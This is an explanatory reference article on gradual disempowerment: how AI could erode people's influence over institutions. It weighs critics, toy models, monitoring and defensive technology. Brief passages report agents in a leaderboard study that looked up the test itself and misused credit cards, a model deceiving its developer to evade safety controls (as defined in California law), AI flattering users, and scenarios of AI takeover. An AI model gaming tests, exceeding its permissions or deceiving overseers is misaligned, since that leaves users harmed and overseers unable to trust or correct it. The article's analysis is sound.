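Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar slide in 2019 in *What Failure Looks Like*. In his account, AI helps more with goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, than with goals they care about, such as reducing crime. As society hands more decisions to systems that pursue the measurable goals, people slowly lose the ability to correct the problem, and humanity goes "out with a whimper". In 2021 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with one another. None of them intends harm, but together they use up resources that people need and machines don't, eventually including oxygen. Kulveit and colleagues add an explanation of why institutions have treated people tolerably well, which also gives reason to expect that treatment to change.

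In 2025 the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive existential risks, such as an overt AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many lesser harms build up and interact. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists the harms in Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario, which include manipulation, attacks on digital security, surveillance, lost trust and economic disruption. These harms wear down a society's resilience until a chain of events causes it to collapse.

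Kasirzadeh's scenario resembles Carpenter and colleagues' lake, where a slow build-up makes the next shock more dangerous. Backups and emergency plans would still be useful in her scenario, because a well-prepared society might survive the last shock. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario doesn't require a last shock, so people could lose control even if all the emergency plans worked perfectly.

### A society that always recovers

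A toy model can show how this is possible. The model is this reference's own illustration, and none of the writers discussed here uses it. Let x be the public's influence over its institutions, from 0 for none to 1 for complete influence. Let h be the force that restores influence after a loss, which comes from the institutions' reliance on people, and let c be a steady erosion. Influence then changes over time according to

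dx/dt = h·x(1 − x) − c·x

The restoring term is small when people have almost no influence, because they have little to rebuild with, and when they have nearly all of it, because little remains to regain. If h is larger than c, influence settles at 1 − c/h. Near that level, a small disturbance fades at the rate h − c, so the recovery time, in which society regains about 63 per cent of a small loss, is 1/(h − c). With erosion fixed at c = 0.2 a year, the results are as follows.

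| Restoring force h (per year) | Level at which influence settles | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 5 years |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 20 years |
| 0.2 | 0 | Never recovers |

Suppose h has fallen to 0.4 and influence to 0.5. The government then takes emergency powers after a cyberattack, which cuts influence to 0.4. Over the next few years, influence climbs back towards 0.5. An official who defines resilience as a return to the previous level will record a success, and will do so after every later attack. But influence doesn't return to 0.8, its level when h was 1.0. Backups and fast repairs can make the drop after an attack smaller, but they don't change h or c.

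In the last row of the table, if influence stands at 0.2 when h reaches 0.2, it takes 25 years to halve and another 50 to halve again. No year in that period looks like a crisis. Recovery from shocks still matters, because losses accumulate when the recovery time is long. With a recovery time of 20 years, an attack every five years would hold influence well below its usual level.

The model treats public influence as a single number, although people might lose control over the economy and keep it over local schools. The erosion rate is invented. More importantly, the model assumes that the restoring force depends on institutions' reliance on people, which critics of Kulveit and colleagues dispute. If courts, constitutions and habit can supply that force without such reliance, public influence could survive automation. The model doesn't prove that AI will lower h, or that h will ever fall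 as far as c.

The model also doesn't support the claim that the loss would be permanent. If h returned to 1.0 when influence was only 0.01, influence would reach 0.4 in about five and a half years. Permanent disempowerment requires a further assumption, such as a restoring force that weakens as people lose influence.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes that governments neglect slow problems because visible crises get the attention. In Sahoo's account, each crisis uses up emergency funds and pulls analysts away from prevention, and the people who could forecast long-term risks leave because of constant interruptions. Once human capacity falls below a threshold, rebuilding it looks too expensive to justify, since an AI system can do the work immediately. In Sahoo's simulations, institutions reach that threshold in 15 to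 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with procedures for contesting AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems.

Those figures are very weak evidence about real governments because, much like the table above, they come from equations and assumptions that one author chose. The mechanism is plausible, though, and easy to recognise in an ordinary office. It also implies that a government could get worse at noticing drift by assigning its best people to shocks, which is awkward for resilience policy. Sahoo would protect prevention budgets so that a crisis can't use them up, and would reserve some important decisions for slow human deliberation, accepting the waste.

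### What might slow the loss

Kulveit and colleagues suggest four kinds of intervention. The first is to measure how much influence people and AI systems have in the economy, culture and politics, to detect any decline in human influence. The second is to limit AI's influence, for instance through mandatory human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, or social norms that favour human decisions. The third is to strengthen people's influence through better democratic processes, AI systems that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent their interests. The fourth is to research how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with people. Researchers currently concentrate on aligning one AI system with one developer's intentions, which Kulveit and colleagues consider necessary but insufficient.

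In the toy model, limits on AI would slow the fall in h, and better democratic processes might replace some of the restoring force that people used to get from being needed. But the authors admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their proposals are therefore hard to compare with a backup system, which engineers know how to build and test, and someone can accept their diagnosis while doubting every remedy they list.

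How much harm limits on AI do depends on what would happen to human influence without them. A rule that keeps people in charge of a hospital's decisions may preserve professional judgement, or it may lead to the deaths of patients whom a better system would have saved. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of apparent disempowerment could look like utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI management, but it worries about an unintended handover of control that few people would endorse on reflection.

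### Whether competition forces the outcome

Kulveit and colleagues think competition puts anyone who insists on keeping people involved at a disadvantage. A company that keeps human managers loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restrains its companies falls behind its rivals. Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism, the idea that technology develops on its own course and society has to follow. They think law, institutions and deliberate choices shape how AI affects people.

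Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. In "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they think that requiring a person to approve every AI decision would destroy most of the benefit of automation. The person would then either approve decisions without checking them or lose out to a competitor with a less safe arrangement.

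Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, think other forms of control can survive competition, such as periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. They compare this shift to the Industrial Revolution, after which factory workers did less lifting and spent more time running and watching machines. They expect market forces to bring this shift about, because poorly controlled AI will make too many expensive mistakes.

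This is a decent argument about accidents, but it addresses only part of the worry about disempowerment. An AI system can be well controlled, doing exactly what a company wants, and still free the company from needing anyone's cooperation. The welfare agency's supplier could audit its system every week without giving the claimant any way to challenge a decision. Control also needn't employ many people, since Narayanan and Kapoor's own list of promising techniques includes AI judges that assess proposed actions and simpler AI systems that oversee more capable ones.

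Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence on races between companies. American garment makers, meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once competed by neglecting safety, because the harm fell on workers and customers. These races ended when regulators made the companies bear the consequences themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar rules to work for AI, one sector at a time. They also doubt that countries will race to adopt AI carelessly, since accidents mostly hurt the country where they happen. They compare AI adoption to nuclear power, which never set off the kind of race that nuclear weapons did and met a powerful public backlash in many countries.

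Those cases refute strict determinism by showing that competition doesn't always win, but they are less reassuring if the state itself is changing. Meatpacking reformers could appeal to a government that needed workers and voters, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that future governments will need workers and voters as much. The comparison with nuclear power is also incomplete, because Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI on the grounds that it is secret and has its own dynamics. Yet rivalry between armed states is one of the strongest reasons a government might have for removing slow human decisions.

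Narayanan and Kapoor compare their focus on systemic harms, which they think are unlikely to be existential, to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. But they say her scenario still relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about "the current path of capitalism". That phrase could also describe much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because both groups expect ordinary people and organisations to cause the harm while pursuing their own interests.

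The two groups don't seem to have answered each other directly. Narayanan and Kapoor engage with Kasirzadeh when they discuss slow harms, and Kulveit and colleagues have published their most detailed replies to critics within AI safety. This is a pity, because the disagreement about whether such harms could become permanent is the one that most affects policy. Narayanan and Kapoor state their view on it in a sentence and don't defend it at length. They also decline to look beyond a world in which people still control AI, because they think someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted electricity. Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with what happens after people lose that control.

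### Who would lose power

Davidson (2025), who takes AI catastrophe seriously, gives the fullest criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over everyone else. He accepts that most people could lose their influence, but he doesn't see how the process would disempower the presidents and chief executives at the top. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

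Davidson's main reason is that the owners of capital are human, and they would receive all income if human labour became worthless. Their AI advisers could invest for them as well as anyone else's could. Even if AI systems earned wages, developers could copy them so cheaply that competition would push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax anything left over at more than 50 per cent. Davidson expects people to shape culture too, as long as they have most of the money, because they buy it.

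Kulveit replied in the comments under Davidson's post that ownership is less secure than it looks, because property rights last only while a state enforces them. People who live on investments or redistributed taxes therefore depend more heavily on the state. He added that a person can nominally own something and have no say over it. His example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could spend the money its forerunners collected, but today's king has practically no say in what it collects or how the government uses it.

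Davidson asked why the state would become more important, since property already depends on it completely. Another participant answered on Kulveit's behalf that someone who loses their savings but can still work won't starve, while a pensioner who loses a pension might. This seems right, and it gives shifted burdens a concrete meaning. People who can't earn a wage are more exposed to a single large failure of the state, which they could otherwise survive by working.

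The example of the king supports Kulveit's argument less than it first appears to. A commenter pointed out that British kings didn't lose their powers in a smooth, unnoticed process. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, and later monarchs gave up power peacefully after seeing what had happened to the others. The same commenter suggested a better example, in which aristocrats read Voltaire because he was wittier than anyone on their own side, and some of them came to agree with him. AI systems that write the most engaging material might persuade people to hand over power in a similar way. But witty writing was scarce in the eighteenth century. If AI makes it easy to produce, people who want to keep power can use it to argue their own side.

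Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment could happen even if AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well. Davidson says he would worry about disempowerment far less if AI behaved that way. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would be aligned with. He argues that officials would gradually do little more than sign documents if it served the government as an institution, and that a republic would turn into a dictatorship if it served the president personally. Davidson answers that officials would presumably see the first outcome coming and change the AI's goals. That depends on whether they can still understand the system and agree on what to change, which the welfare agency's staff could no longer do.

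Davidson also thinks society can wait to address gradual disempowerment. A coup or an AI takeover might leave no time to respond, but a slow process gives people years to understand it, with very capable AI to help them. If AI is aligned well enough not to seize power, he expects millions of copies of it to improve alignment further, so mild misalignment may not last long. He then tries to make the best case against his own view. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, hundreds of others sell products based on their models, and people adopt ideologies that excuse whatever they are doing to keep up. They come to prefer AI that flatters them, so nobody gets a clear warning. Stopping the process would require agreement among too many people who distrust one another. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still less likely than the dangers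 he ranks above it.

A co-author of the paper gave a simpler reason why powerful people might not act. They could knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI takes over afterwards. Anyone who refused would have to compete with those who accepted. This is possible, but it depends on the choices of a very small number of people, some of whom would have good reason and ample means to cooperate.

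Davidson's argument that not every human would lose power is the stronger one. For most of the public, though, losing influence to a thousand shareholders may not be very different from losing it to a machine-run economy. The distinction does affect who might support a remedy. Narayanan, Kapoor and Buterin already want to prevent concentrated power, so they can accept Davidson's version of the problem more easily than the original.

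### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the people in these scenarios are too passive. He thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out how people resist when they notice what is happening. In the toy model, h would then rise as x falls, and a strong enough effect could stop the decline.

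Jedlička points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to poison training data, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 for rules about its use. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's Communist Party controls more tightly how companies deploy AI, so he expects several different futures, whereas Kulveit and colleagues foresee a global and permanent loss.

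His claim that people will resist has stronger historical support than any hope that they will succeed. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The writers' strike, by contrast, worked because the writers could withhold scripts that the studios needed, but AI may remove that reliance on people. Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt only briefly, and suppose that a state with AI-enhanced security forces could contain it. If so, protests have the best chance while employers and governments still need the protesters.

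Jedlička imagines that people who have lost work or autonomy to AI would form a movement against it, and that a bloc of "AI loyalists" would oppose them. The loyalists would be investors, suppliers and employees whose livelihoods depend on the industry. The conflict could begin before AI has done most of what either side expects, because people act on what they believe is coming, just as depositors can empty a healthy bank because they expect it to fail. He calls such a break a "social singularity". If he is right, neglecting gradual disempowerment may eventually lead to a shock, in the form of a political conflict that no backup system can repair.

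### Whether institutions served people to begin with

Another criticism is that economies and governments may not have been well aligned with people before AI. If so, there may be less to lose, or AI may only be continuing a decline that started long ago. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded in 2014 that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. Later critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans want the same thing on most questions, so the finding concerns a minority of cases. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the government obeys voters because it depends on them.

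Kulveit and colleagues claim only that the systems are fairly aligned, not that they are just. 80,000 Hours defends this modest claim by pointing out that over the long run, the human population has grown enormously and people have become richer and live longer, despite wars and air pollution. This is good evidence that institutions have served people on average. But it can't show how much each cause contributed, because voting rights, reliance on workers and useful technology all grew during roughly the same period. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on reliance on workers having been a major cause.

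A poor starting point could make the problem more urgent. In the toy model, a society that begins at h = 0.4 has much less reliance to lose before its influence runs out than one that begins at 1.0. But a poor starting point also changes what people would want to protect. Someone who thinks the welfare agency treated claimants badly when caseworkers staffed it may prefer a fair AI system with a proper right of appeal, even if rehiring the caseworkers would give the public more leverage over the state.

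## Monitoring and early warning

Whether claimants at the welfare agency would do better with a fair AI system or with the old caseworkers is partly a factual question, and answering it requires knowing how often each gets a decision wrong, how many appeals succeed and whether anyone can still change the outcome. All three groups want society to see more of what AI is doing, but they are looking for different things.

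### What each group would measure

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's capabilities are easier to predict than its effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published a five-year forecast. It was remarkably accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about how society would respond, as he has since conceded.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and call for "evidence-seeking policies". They want governments to fund research on how people use AI, including how attackers use it, since very little is known about that. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, draws on news reports, so it reflects which failures journalists chose to cover. Narayanan and Kapoor also call for mandatory reporting of harmful events and legal protection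 for whistleblowers and outside researchers. They also want to know how heavily people use AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Buterin is more interested in sensors that anyone can run. *d/acc* describes an imagined pandemic in which thousands of people share readings from their air testers. These readings could reveal who is ill and where they have been, so he would protect them with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement about data without revealing it, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to hide individuals.

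A simple form of differential privacy uses coin flips. If the first flip is heads, a device reports its true result. If it is tails, the device flips again and uses that flip to report positive or negative. If 10 per cent of devices have detected the virus, about 30 per cent will report a positive, 5 per cent truthfully and 25 per cent by chance. Health officials can subtract 25 and double the remainder to estimate the true rate, but they can't tell whether any one person's positive was real. With 10,000 devices, the estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point.

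Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence directly. In the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision. In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security services. In culture, they would track how much of what people read and watch still comes from other people. They acknowledge that there is no external standard for judging how well a whole society serves its members.

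Unsupervised spending looks like the most practical of these measures, because payment systems could log whether a person approved each purchase. AI's share of GDP could mislead, since GDP counts what people pay. If a system that costs £2,000 a year replaces an employee who earned £40,000, AI's measured share hardly rises, even though a person has lost their job. None of these measures would answer Davidson's question of whether influence has passed to machines or to their owners.

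### A bank that reports fewer mistakes

A hypothetical bank receives 20,000 loan applications a year, and an AI system recommends a decision on each one. Loan officers review most of the recommendations in the first year but very few by the fourth.

In the fourth year, a software update makes the system misread the income of self-employed people and wrongly refuse loans to 212 of them. An incident report would record the date, the version of the system, the cause, the number of people affected, what they lost, how long the bank took to notice and how it put things right. If the bank notices the next day, reverses the update and offers all 212 people a loan, it has handled the incident well.

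An influence metric would record how the bank works when nothing is going wrong. It might cover the share of recommendations a person reviews, how often reviewers change them, how much the system can lend without approval, and how many employees could assess an application without the system. It might also cover whether the directors wrote the lending rules or accepted what the system proposed. The bank's record could look like this, with invented numbers.

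| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 12 | 3 |
| Typical time to fix an incident | 9 days | 1 day |
| Recommendations a person reviewed | 90% | 6% |
| Reviewed recommendations the officer changed | 8% | 0.5% |
| Decisions changed by a person | 1,440 | 6 |
| Staff who could assess a loan unaided | 40 | 3 |

The number of incidents a bank reports is the number that happened multiplied by the chance that somebody noticed. If there were 20 incidents in the first year and staff noticed 60 per cent of them, the bank reported 12. If there were 30 in the fourth year and staff noticed 10 per cent, it reported 3. A regulator who sees only the top two rows will conclude that the bank has become safer, which may or may not be true. Loan officers used to notice the incidents, so the loss of human influence can make the record look better. This should worry even a regulator who cares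 only about incidents.

The influence figures are ambiguous too. Officers might change fewer recommendations because the system has improved, and some applicants may be glad to avoid a loan officer's prejudices. The bank could find out by planting 100 files with bad recommendations among the real ones, as airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If officers catch 70 of them in both years, they are probably agreeing with the system because it is right. If they catch only 15 in the fourth year, they have mostly stopped checking.

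### Reporting incidents

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

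The rule is designed for shocks. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers can therefore keep many near misses to themselves. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they expect small, visible failures to warn society. American pilots, by contrast, have been able to report near misses to NASA confidentially since 1976, with some protection from penalties.

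None of this would apply to the bank, because it isn't a developer, its 212 refusals fall far short of the threshold, and the disappearance of 1,434 human decisions a year isn't an incident.

### Measuring what AI can do

Reports arrive after something has gone wrong. Earlier warning requires testing new models and deciding in advance which results should prompt action. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which puts AI agents through the same tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their 2025 paper covered 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total. They also used a language model to inspect the logs and found behavior that the scores alone would have hidden. Some agents searched online for the test itself instead of doing the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights.

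A leaderboard like this could work as a warning system. For example, a government might agree to check hospitals' defences as soon as any agent breaks into a simulated company network unaided. But the tests have to keep up with the agents. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, report that the abilities most useful for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

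One reason is cost. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work if two specialists attempted every task. This would easily cost a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

The most important work is often the hardest to score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its test tasks as "cleaner" than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the results useful, but they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, compared with "clearly below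 the bar" a year earlier. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Even on the cleaner tasks, the trend in scores is more certain than the scores themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift a model's score by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, in either direction. Because scores double about every four months, an alarm set at a fixed score could go off almost five months early or late. METR's headline score is also the length of task a model completes half the time, whereas a bank would want to know the length it completes 99 times out of 100. METR says that measuring this accurately would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

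Outside evaluators also depend on what companies let them publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is respectable, and someone who favours nonproliferation might call the redactions a safety measure, but they leave readers to trust METR about much that they cannot check. METR did have the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. Buterin's cryptography could help to prove that a hidden figure is genuine, but it would help less here because much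 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Measuring influence in conversations

The best direct evidence on human agency comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic when it came out. The others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

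Researchers looked for conversations that could leave someone with false beliefs, or that showed someone handing over moral judgements or important personal decisions to the AI. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human rater's.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 per cent of those about software development. There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, people seemed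 to have adopted false beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it ("it wasn't me"). These figures are probably underestimates, because few people return to a chatbot to say that they regret its advice.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They rose even within the riskiest topics, so a shift in topics doesn't fully explain the increase. The researchers don't claim to know the cause. The people who give feedback may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to confide in an AI.

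Users also gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had judged or acted against their own values, but not where they had adopted false beliefs. A company that relied on satisfaction scores to detect lost agency could therefore be misled, at least until its users regretted something.

The study measures something narrower than the disempowerment Kulveit and colleagues fear. It counts people as disempowered when their beliefs are inaccurate or when their judgements and actions don't fit their own values. Even a prisoner can be empowered in this sense, and so can a loan applicant who understands exactly why the bank refused her, disagrees, and has nobody to appeal to. A researcher would need the bank's records to identify a case like hers, because one conversation with a chatbot wouldn't be enough.

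### Who gets to see the data

Optimists and structural-risk theorists both support transparency about companies and public bodies. Narayanan and Kapoor endorsed it even in a joint statement with the *AI 2027* team, which expects far faster progress than Narayanan and Kapoor do. Buterin wants power to depend less on trust in whoever is in charge. Kulveit and colleagues need the data that transparency would provide to find out whether their own claims are right.

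Optimists and structural-risk theorists agree less about data on individuals. Narayanan and Kapoor note that proprietary models make it easier to monitor how people use AI, which would help catch attackers. Buterin would object to a central authority that could read everyone's conversations. Another reason for caution is Kulveit and colleagues' fear that a state with AI-powered security forces could prevent protest before it starts. Counting what happens inside a bank or ministry is safer in this respect than monitoring the people it serves.

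Data collected to detect sudden shocks isn't enough to detect gradual drift, but the missing figures needn't be hard to add. A bank, for example, could log whether a person or an AI approved each loan. Narayanan and Kapoor already want adoption statistics to distinguish AI that assists workers from AI that replaces them, and consequential uses from trivial ones. If published every year, those statistics would give Kulveit and colleagues much of the data they need to track drift.

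Agreeing on when to act is harder, because a fall in human review from 90 per cent to 70, and then to 40, does not prompt a response the way an incident does. Kulveit and colleagues list the point at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question. A regulator could still choose a rough trigger, such as an investigation whenever loan officers catch fewer than half of the planted errors. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept that trigger as a form of audit, but they would probably resist a rule forcing the bank to resume reviewing 90 per cent of its loans, since they oppose having a person approve every AI decision.

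## Defensive technology

Early warning helps only if people can act on it. A health ministry that learns of a new virus a week early still needs a way to stop it, and a bank that hears about a new hacking tool needs software the tool can't break. Buterin wants to build such defences in advance. Attackers can use AI too, so the value of his programme depends partly on what happens when attack and defence improve together.

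### When both sides get stronger

The offence-defence balance is the cost of attacking relative to the cost of defending, which scholars of war often express as a ratio. If an army worth $3 million can just overcome a defence worth $1 million, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that using a single ratio assumes $6 million would also just overcome $2 million. They argue that the ratio often changes as both sides spend more, first in the attacker's favour and later in the defender's.

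An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half a border, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. France left the Belgian border outside its Maginot Line, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

Their model of software works in a similar way. A program has N flaws that nobody has found. The attacker's effort turns up A of them at random, the defenders' effort turns up D, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders missed. On average,

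usable flaws = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the two searches will rarely turn up the same one. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. Beyond that, the growing overlap between the searches reduces the number to 1.6 when each side finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten, at which point even an attacker with ten times the defenders' budget would have no usable flaws.

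AI that finds flaws automatically strengthens attackers and defenders together, which could help attackers for a while before it helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the short-term effect "ambiguous", because both sides may use similar tools that find the same flaws, so their discoveries would overlap sooner. In the long run, defenders have to find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones. That may be harder if AI also makes new software very cheap to write.

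The pattern doesn't hold for missile defense. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss, five of ten missiles get through, and fifty of a hundred. More spending on both sides means more hits, unless the ship can fill the sky with interceptors, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt. They left phishing and pathogen attacks for later work, so their model gives some reason for optimism about software but none yet about biology.

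A partial improvement in defence could make matters worse between armed states. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because peace is then cheap to maintain. They do worst when neither attack nor defence has a large advantage, because deterrence is expensive and wars are large. They do somewhat better than that when attack is so easy that wars are frequent but short. This is a problem for anyone who wants to shift the military balance gradually. It doesn't apply to clean air, because protection against viruses doesn't depend on deterrence.

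### Four fields of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. All four contain something that already works.

For physical defence, *d/acc* recommends solar panels and batteries, which people can rely on when a central system fails. Hurricane Maria destroyed most of Puerto Rico's electricity grid in 2017, and some households waited almost a year for power. Casa Pueblo, a community centre in the mountain town of Adjuntas, had its own solar panels, and neighbours went there to charge phones and run medical equipment. Solar panels make an attack on the grid less damaging without having to intercept anything, so they avoid the problem with missiles.

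For biological defence, Buterin emphasises the discovery that viruses such as Covid spread mainly through the air. Clean air protects people from a new pathogen before anyone has identified it. One way to clean the air is to fix ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling, where they kill microbes in the rising air without shining on anyone. In a study published in 2009, Rod Escombe and colleagues tested this in a tuberculosis ward in Lima. They piped the ward's air to guinea pigs on the roof, sending it to one group on days when the lamps were on and to another on days when they were off. About 35 per cent of the animals that breathed untreated air became infected, compared with 9.5 per cent of those that breathed treated air.

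This is a large effect, but the guinea pigs breathed only air from the ward, whereas people move around, eat together and visit friends. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues tested ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of Australian care homes. The main result of their trial, published in 2025, was a small reduction in respiratory infections that could have been due to chance. The lamps clearly disinfect air, but the number of infections they prevent depends on how much time people spend in treated rooms, so treating only a few rooms may achieve little.

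Buterin's favourite information defence is Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write and rate short corrections to misleading posts, and X displays a correction only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that adding a note reduced a post's later reposts by about 46 per cent. Over the post's whole life the reduction was only about 11 per cent, because most reposting had happened before the note appeared.

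Buterin's examples of cyber defence include sandboxing, which confines a program so that a fault in it can't spread, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that software has a given property. Formal verification was rare when he wrote in January 2025, and AI has since made it much more common.

Buterin noticed that tools that help people survive an emergency often also improve ordinary life. Solar panels cut electricity bills, and cleaner air in schools could reduce sick days. This is probably his best answer to the worry that nobody will pay for defences against something that may never happen. The argument is weaker for security updates, which bring no visible benefit even when they work.

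### Giving defenders the first turn

Some of these ideas were tested in cybersecurity in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser (Insurance Journal, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated*, 2026). Anthropic limited access to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing instead of putting the model on general sale (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, 2026). The companies could then repair their software before attackers had anything similar, so in the terms of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, Anthropic tried to raise D before A.

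The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a flaw from working out how to exploit it. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws entering public records was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. It is difficult to judge from these figures how good the model was, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. This uncertainty matters less for the offence-defence balance, because the defenders found far more flaws either way.

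Epoch AI also reports that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used library for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The maintainers had already run several AI scanners on the code, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that Mythos Preview was better than those earlier tools. Another explanation could be that there was little left to find, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts for defenders who have searched thoroughly. One exceptionally well-audited library isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

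Where the model did help, people still had to check its findings and write the fixes. Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantage in finding flaws may have been that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws were serious, both of which save reviewers time. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) suggests that results may depend on how well people direct such models and check what the models find.

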